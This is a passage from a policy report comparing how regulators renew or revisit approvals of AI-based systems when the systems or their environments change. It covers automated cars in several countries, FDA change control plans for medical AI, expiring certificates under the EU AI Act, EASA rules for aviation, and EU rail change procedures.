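### German inspections and the duties of holders

Ullrich and colleagues take Germany's main vehicle inspection as a model. Under the country's road licensing regulations, a new private car needs its first inspection after 36 months and then one every 24 months. Inspectors from organisations such as TÜV and DEKRA examine the car, and if it passes they attach a sticker with the date of the next inspection. If the sticker has expired, the registration authority may restrict the car's use or ban it from the road, but this does not affect the approval of the car's type.

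German law divides responsibility further for vehicles that operate without a human driver in a defined area. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permit, and an authority of the federal state approves the area. A technical supervisor, who need not be in the vehicle, must be able to switch off the driving function and approve certain manoeuvres. The holder, usually the company that runs the vehicle, is responsible for maintenance.

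The ordinance on autonomous vehicles, as issued in 2022, sets much shorter intervals for the holder's own checks. The holder must carry out an extended check every day before the vehicle goes into service, covering parts such as the brakes, steering, lights and sensors. The vehicle also needs a complete check every 90 days, following the operating manual. The manufacturer writes this manual and so largely determines what the holder looks for.

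Daily and complete checks are good at finding a dirty camera or a sensor that a minor collision has moved, but not at finding an outdated detector. A fleet of 2,000 vehicles in daily service would go through 730,000 daily checks and about 8,100 complete checks a year, and every vehicle could pass all of them and still overlook the panels. The holder would learn more about this problem by testing the shared software once on pictures of panels.

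The inspection could at least confirm that a vehicle runs approved software. A text on vehicle inspection from the Council of the EU (2025) lists fault codes and "the valid software version" among the things to examine. This check would identify a car that missed an update, but if the approved version is the one that fails on panels, the car would pass with the wrong detector for the road.

### Britain, China and the United States

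Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024 but is still working out the details. The law lets the government suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and a draft Statement of Safety Principles will guide both authorisation and the monitoring and assessment that follow. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, covers traffic rules, hazards, changing road and weather conditions, and operation within defined limits, among other subjects. It supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. Using the same principles before and after authorisation is a good basis for repeated checks because it gives the regulator a standard for judging how the car currently drives. Without metrics, though, the manufacturer and the regulator could draw different conclusions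 from the same field data.

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It covers cars, buses and trucks that can drive themselves in certain conditions, with or without a person ready to take over, but not automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must improve their safety assurance throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. China told the UN working party in January that its national rule built on the draft template and added more detailed provisions.

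The Chinese standard applies to new types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers of types already on the market therefore cannot rely indefinitely on having met an older standard. The second date works like a single compulsory renewal in response to a changed requirement. If the roads later change but the requirement does not, no such date applies, and the ministry depends on the manufacturer's life-cycle duties and its own supervision.

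The United States had no federal safety standard specific to automated driving when Sidley reviewed the field in March 2026. NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes, investigates defects and oversees recalls. A recall can be fast and specific, as Waymo's restrictions on freeway driving were, but it begins after someone has found a defect. The manufacturer must fix that defect but doesn't have to show that the rest of its safety case still holds. States can also act, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November.

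Several federal changes are pending. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Proposals to adapt two standards, on transmission controls and brakes, were still not final in July. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and continuous monitoring, and will take comments until July 31, 2027. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in the 1998 Agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting a new template, and to give the World Forum a reason if they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its law.

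### Criticism from industry and road-user groups

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both think that the UN draft's comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" is insufficient without a way to measure it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to develop objective criteria so that the agency can enforce the comparison. The alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until research has produced such criteria. That standard is familiar in American law but no easier to measure, so an engineer still could not use it to determine how many missed closures are too many.

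The alliance and Consumer Reports disagree more sharply about who should review a safety case. The alliance objects that review before deployment amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure. It adds that no country yet has the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for, and that slow reviews would delay safer technology. It would accept audits and document reviews under a separate regulation. Consumer Reports argues that without independent review, a safety case is a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggests that NHTSA or independent experts assess the case.

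The shortage of assessors is a problem, but it also weakens the case for the alliance's alternative, auditing after deployment, because audits require the same expertise. The cars are already on the road during such an audit, too. Requiring outside review for the first approval and for changes to safety-critical functions, and sampling smaller updates, would assign the few available assessors to the work where a mistake could do the most harm.

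The alliance also warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow down the frequent updates that improve a system. It asks for rules that allow small changes to the ODD without full recertification. The proposed UN guidance on moving into new areas partly meets this request. The authority still needs to know about such a move, because the assumption that road crews use cones may be wrong across the next border.

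The industry alliance also objects to the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions, which it calls unachievable. Guidance proposed by SAE is more practical. If the system helped cause a collision during the manufacturer's real-world tests or the confirmatory tests, it does not automatically fail, but the manufacturer has to analyse the root cause and show before approval how it has dealt with it. In-service monitoring covers collisions after deployment.

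American manufacturers also fear that courts will use their safety cases against them. The alliance wants limits on the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits, and protection for trade secrets. Some protection may be justified, since engineers have a reason not to write down their doubts if they expect them to appear in court, and later checks depend on those records. But the data that Consumer Reports wants, such as distance driven and whether the car left its ODD, could be published without revealing how a detector works.

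The FIA, whose member clubs represent motorists, welcomed the UN rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director Stefano Ammirati asks regulators to monitor real-world results and change the rules as evidence accumulates. He also insists that responsibility must not pass to the user while the system is driving. Clear responsibility also helps when approval is renewed. A car's owner cannot retrain the detector or find out how the rest of the fleet handles panels, so the manufacturer or fleet operator must be responsible for keeping the safety evidence current.

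### Which approvals have to be renewed

The table separates what recurs on a schedule from what lasts until someone intervenes.

| Regime | Recurring check or expiry date | Lasts until withdrawn or changed | What can prompt a new check of the driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, expected in 2027 | Audits of the safety management system, periodic reports | Approval of the vehicle type | Reported occurrences, audits, updates |
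| UN Regulation 156 | Certificate for the update management system, at most three years in the original version | Approval of the vehicle type | An update |
| Germany | Main inspection of private cars after 36 months, then every 24; daily and 90-day checks by holders of autonomous vehicles | Type approval or operating permit | Reports, updates and official investigations |
| Britain, detailed rules in preparation | Continuing assessment against the safety principles | Authorisation | Poor results in use |
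| China, from July 2027 | One deadline for all types, July 1, 2028 | Market access under the standard | Supervision by the ministry |
| United States | No renewal of the federal certification | The manufacturer's own certification | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

Regulation 185 comes closest to what Ullrich and colleagues propose, because its monitoring duty covers the whole fleet and feeds back into the safety case. But the approval still stays in place by default, and if the manufacturer's reports show nothing unusual, the authority has no fixed date on which it must check whether the old evidence still applies. The German inspection takes place on fixed dates, but the inspector examines the individual car.

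Regulators could combine the two without making every approval expire. At each external audit, the manufacturer could submit a new random sample of field data and a list of the assumptions behind its most important safety claims, with current evidence for each assumption. If it could not show that crews still mark closures with cones, its vehicles would lose permission to drive through roadworks until it had tested the detector on whatever crews use instead. The rest of the approval could continue. The manufacturer would regularly bear the burden of proof, and an authority with few assessors could concentrate on the assumptions most likely to be out of date.

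## Renewed approval in medicine, aviation, rail and EU AI law

Vehicle authorities normally review a software update after the manufacturer has developed it. The US medical device regulator can approve an update before it is developed. European aviation and rail authorities have long had procedures for changes to approved equipment and now have to fit learned systems into them. The EU's AI Act, which covers many kinds of products and services, adds certificates that expire. These four regimes all cover changes to a product more thoroughly than changes in its environment.

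### Medicine: approving a change in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell the device, and again for any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

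- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the pass marks for the tests.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

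A plan can cover retraining on new data, support for another manufacturer's scanner, or an extra input such as the patient's age, but not a new intended use for the device.

In one FDA example, software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA does not specify numbers, so suppose the authorised version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan accepts a fall of at most three points, to 87%. The retrained version gives fewer false alarms and detects 445 of 500 emergencies in the test, or 89%. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 86.7%, which is below 87%, so the new version fails. With the same detection rate in 1,000 emergencies, the limit would be 87.4% and the version would pass. The maker therefore has to work out in advance how many test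 cases it needs.

If the version passes, the maker updates the instructions, informs the hospitals and releases the version. If it fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it. In another variant of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker must submit a new application to claim that ability, because the plan contained no test for it.

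The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. If the maker compared it only with the previous version, four updates could each lower the detection rate by two percentage points and still pass a large test with a three-point margin. The rate would then fall from 90% to 82%.

The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, or that develops differently at each hospital. It suggests that makers set clear limits on such updates and discuss them with the agency early. In practice, makers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI.

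### An update to a lung diagnosis system

The Fibresolve system looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, in CT scans. Its developers describe an update under an authorised plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when that information is missing.

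The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 recognised 37 of them and version 1 recognised 34. Among the 217 other patients, version 2 was right about 191 and version 1 about 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, so version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 11% of such comparisons, so the improvement may be due to chance.

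The plan did not require version 2 to improve on version 1. It had to meet the original minimum scores and show that it was less than ten percentage points worse, which it did easily. But that margin is wide for a system that finds only 41% of cases. In a large enough test, a version that found 33% would also have passed.

The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients is a good way to measure the effect of the update, but it would not show whether newer scanners or a different mix of patients have made both versions less accurate for patients scanned in 2026.

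The FDA's guidance addresses this problem by suggesting that makers explain how they will keep their datasets relevant as equipment, medical practice and patients change, and whether drift in the data will trigger retraining. However, while a plan removes an obstacle to updating an outdated model, it does not by itself oblige anyone to update the model, and a maker that never uses its plan does not violate it.

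### Few plans and little monitoring

Most AI devices have no such plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4%). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of these plans included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

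Other counts are higher, though plans are a small minority in every count. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025 alone. That is 50 in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. One likely reason for the difference is the quality of the records, since the FDA's database and its device summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

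The same radiology study found that the public summaries included no continuous performance monitoring and no drift thresholds for retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the device cannot check whether they do.

Monitoring is also rare among AI devices in general. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual losses of accuracy because they are not reportable events. For instance, a hospital has to report a death, but not a rise from 8% to 12% in the share of tumours a model misses.

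Recalls don't fill this gap. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 study in which makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were concentrated soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. This pattern suggests problems that existed at release. It does not show that drift is rare, since a slow decline may never lead to a recall. Clearances for American devices currently have no expiry date, and the study suggests having them lapse after a set time unless the maker supplies confirming data.

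The FDA has started to work on monitoring AI devices after approval. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on these devices discusses plans for detecting drift after approval. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them (FDA (2026)). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor (2026)) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil (2026)) reported a contract for a system to track AI devices in use. More than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, and regulators have had no central way to follow their performance.

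### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or diagnose patients. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an independent organisation called a notified body carries out or checks the assessment.

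The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change after the system's release that was not planned in the original assessment and either alters the system's intended purpose or affects its compliance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

This exception resembles the American plan but comes with far less guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. A definition such as "the model will improve with new data" would exclude almost no changes. A more useful one would name the data sources, the parameters that may change and the lowest acceptable score on a fixed test. The paper also notes that European medical device law has no direct equivalent,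 so an update may need a new assessment under one law but not the other.

The Act therefore permits online learning, but providers have to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs distort its later inputs, as in the earlier example of a bank's credit model.

### Expiring certificates and monitoring after sale

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists. To extend it, the provider has to pass a reassessment. Of the four regimes, this comes closest to the regular renewal that Ullrich and colleagues want, because the provider has to produce evidence by a fixed date even if nobody has reported a problem.

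But five years is a long time for a learned system. A harmful change that begins at a random point in that period would continue for an average of two and a half years before the reassessment. In addition, most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so they have no certificate that could expire.

Between assessments, the Act relies on the provider, which must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A high-risk system also has to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. An unchanged system that has become inaccurate because the world has changed can therefore violate the Act, and the provider then has to correct, disable or withdraw it. This depends on the provider noticing the loss of accuracy.

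### When the Act applies, and to what

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in products under the EU's harmonised safety laws from August 2, 2028. The original dates were August 2, 2026, and August 2, 2027, respectively.

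Systems already on the market before these dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must eventually comply. This favours the systems most likely to be outdated, because a provider might lose the exemption by retraining an old model.

The Act's reach depends on the product:

- High-risk medical devices have to meet both the Act and medical device law.
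- For cars, aircraft and trains, most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission has to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for those products. A carmaker therefore gets no four- or five-year expiry date from the Act, and the UN vehicle rules have none for the driving system either.
- Machinery was originally in the same group as medical devices, but the 2026 amendments treat it as a special case, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. They also include a relief mechanism for particular sectors.

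### Aviation: recorded data and locked models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. EASA describes it as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal contains general specifications and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

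Under EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning, the applicant identifies which data the aircraft or ground system must record in operation, then sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. These work like the safety performance indicators used for automated cars, but the evaluation period is explicit. This helps prevent false alarms, because chance alone can easily push a count taken over a short period past its threshold.

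Such a check can detect a change in the world. Some aircraft use infrared cameras to find approach lights by their heat when visibility is poor. The LED lamps replacing older bulbs give off much less heat, so recordings would show that the same camera now finds the lights later.

EASA is stricter about online learning than the FDA or the AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that its proposed framework involves "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems." The framework also initially limits how critical an AI system's task may be. A locked model makes it easier to know which version is in each aircraft. The evidence EASA expects includes performance monitoring and this kind of configuration control.

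The approval of an aircraft type does not expire, although each aircraft normally undergoes an airworthiness review every year. The manufacturer needs approval for design changes and has to investigate failures in service. If EASA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of the type to act. For example, operators might have to stop using the infrared camera at airports with LED lights until the manufacturer has a solution. EASA can issue a directive even if the aircraft hasn't changed, so directives are well suited to AI models that have become outdated.

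### Rail: deciding whether a change is significant

EU rail law has a general procedure for changes that also applies to learned systems. Regulation 402/2013 covers technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway. The company that proposes a change first decides whether it affects safety. If so, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant:

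- how serious the consequences of a failure could be
- how new the technology is
- how complex the change is
- whether the company can monitor it afterwards
- whether the company can reverse it
- how it adds to recent changes that seemed insignificant on their own

For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards and show that it controls the risks. An independent assessment body then checks this work. For other changes, the company records its reasons and needs no outside assessment under this procedure.

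Suppose a railway retrains the obstacle detector of a driverless train. Someone the detector misses could die, the technology is new to rail, and the effects of retraining are hard to predict, so the change looks significant. But the railway can monitor the detector and reload the old version. The regulation assigns no weights to the criteria, so two companies could reach different decisions. The last criterion prevents a company from splitting a large change into many small ones, much as the FDA's comparison with the original version does.

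The next difficulty is showing that the risk is acceptable. The regulation allows a company to do this by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. safe.trAIn (2025), a presentation of a German research project on driverless regional trains, states that rail has no safety standard for AI-based perception. Similar systems in service are also scarce, so the company is left with estimating the risk explicitly.

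The regulation's design target for a technical failure that could directly kill a small number of people is at most one failure in 10 million operating hours. Demonstrating this statistically would take 30 million hours without a failure, by the formula used earlier for cars. A hundred trains each running 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years, and retraining would restart the count.

### What safe.trAIn proposed

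The safe.trAIn project looked for other kinds of evidence while working on an obstacle detector for trains at the highest grade of automation. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* describes these trains as having no driving staff on board, although a control centre can intervene. The project developed a redundant safety architecture, performance measures for the AI, and an example safety case. It also worked on an operational design domain (ODD) for rail, which includes weather, people and other systems near the train. Fraunhofer IKS researched how to monitor this ODD. VDE, a German engineering association, initiated two published specifications through the project, one for terminology and one for the ODD.

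*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for building the safety case and applies it to the driverless train. Engineers list the known weaknesses of learned systems, such as a lack of robustness, and collect evidence that each one is absent. This is more systematic than using one overall test score. But evidence collected before release cannot rule out a later concept shift, so the safety case also needs a monitor and a rule for what to do when the monitor detects a shift.

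According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, the project developed the fully automated system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The project therefore offers a possible way to structure the evidence, but it does not show how such a detector performs over years of passenger service.

### When only the world has changed

One advantage of rail law over road law is that a company that manages railway tracks has to follow the same procedure for its own changes. If it wanted to replace its trackside markers, it would have to consider the effect on safety, including the safety of trains whose cameras read the old ones. In the roadworks example, the road authority had no comparable duty towards the makers of automated cars.

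This helps only when a railway company makes the change. If people start to cross the tracks on a new kind of scooter, nobody has proposed a change, and the operator has to detect the problem as part of its general duty to monitor safety. Aviation is better prepared for such cases because its proposed method sets thresholds in advance and EASA can order action across a fleet. The AI Act adds a fixed date for some systems. The American plan is the weakest because the maker decides whether to include a trigger for drift and whether to use the plan at all.

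| | US medical devices | EU AI Act | European aviation | European rail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a new check** | A significant change; the maker's own tests are enough if the plan covers it | A substantial modification, or the end of a certificate | A design change, or a safety problem in service | A significant change to the railway |
| **Who does it** | The FDA, or the maker under its plan | A notified body or the provider | EASA or an approved design organisation | The company proposing the change and an independent assessment body |
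| **Does approval expire?** | No | Certificates do, after at most four or five years; self-assessments do not | Not for the aircraft type; each aircraft has a yearly review | Generally not for vehicles; the train operator renews its safety certificate at least every five years |
| **Online learning** | Possible under an authorised plan, but uncommon | Allowed within limits fixed in advance | Barred in safety-related systems under the proposal | No specific rule, but hard to combine with assessing changes beforehand |
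| **If the world changes and the product does not** | The maker may notice and retrain; the FDA has no scheduled review | The provider must monitor and correct; some systems face reassessment at renewal | Recorded data can exceed a threshold, and EASA can order action | A railway company assesses changes it makes itself; operators monitor for the rest |
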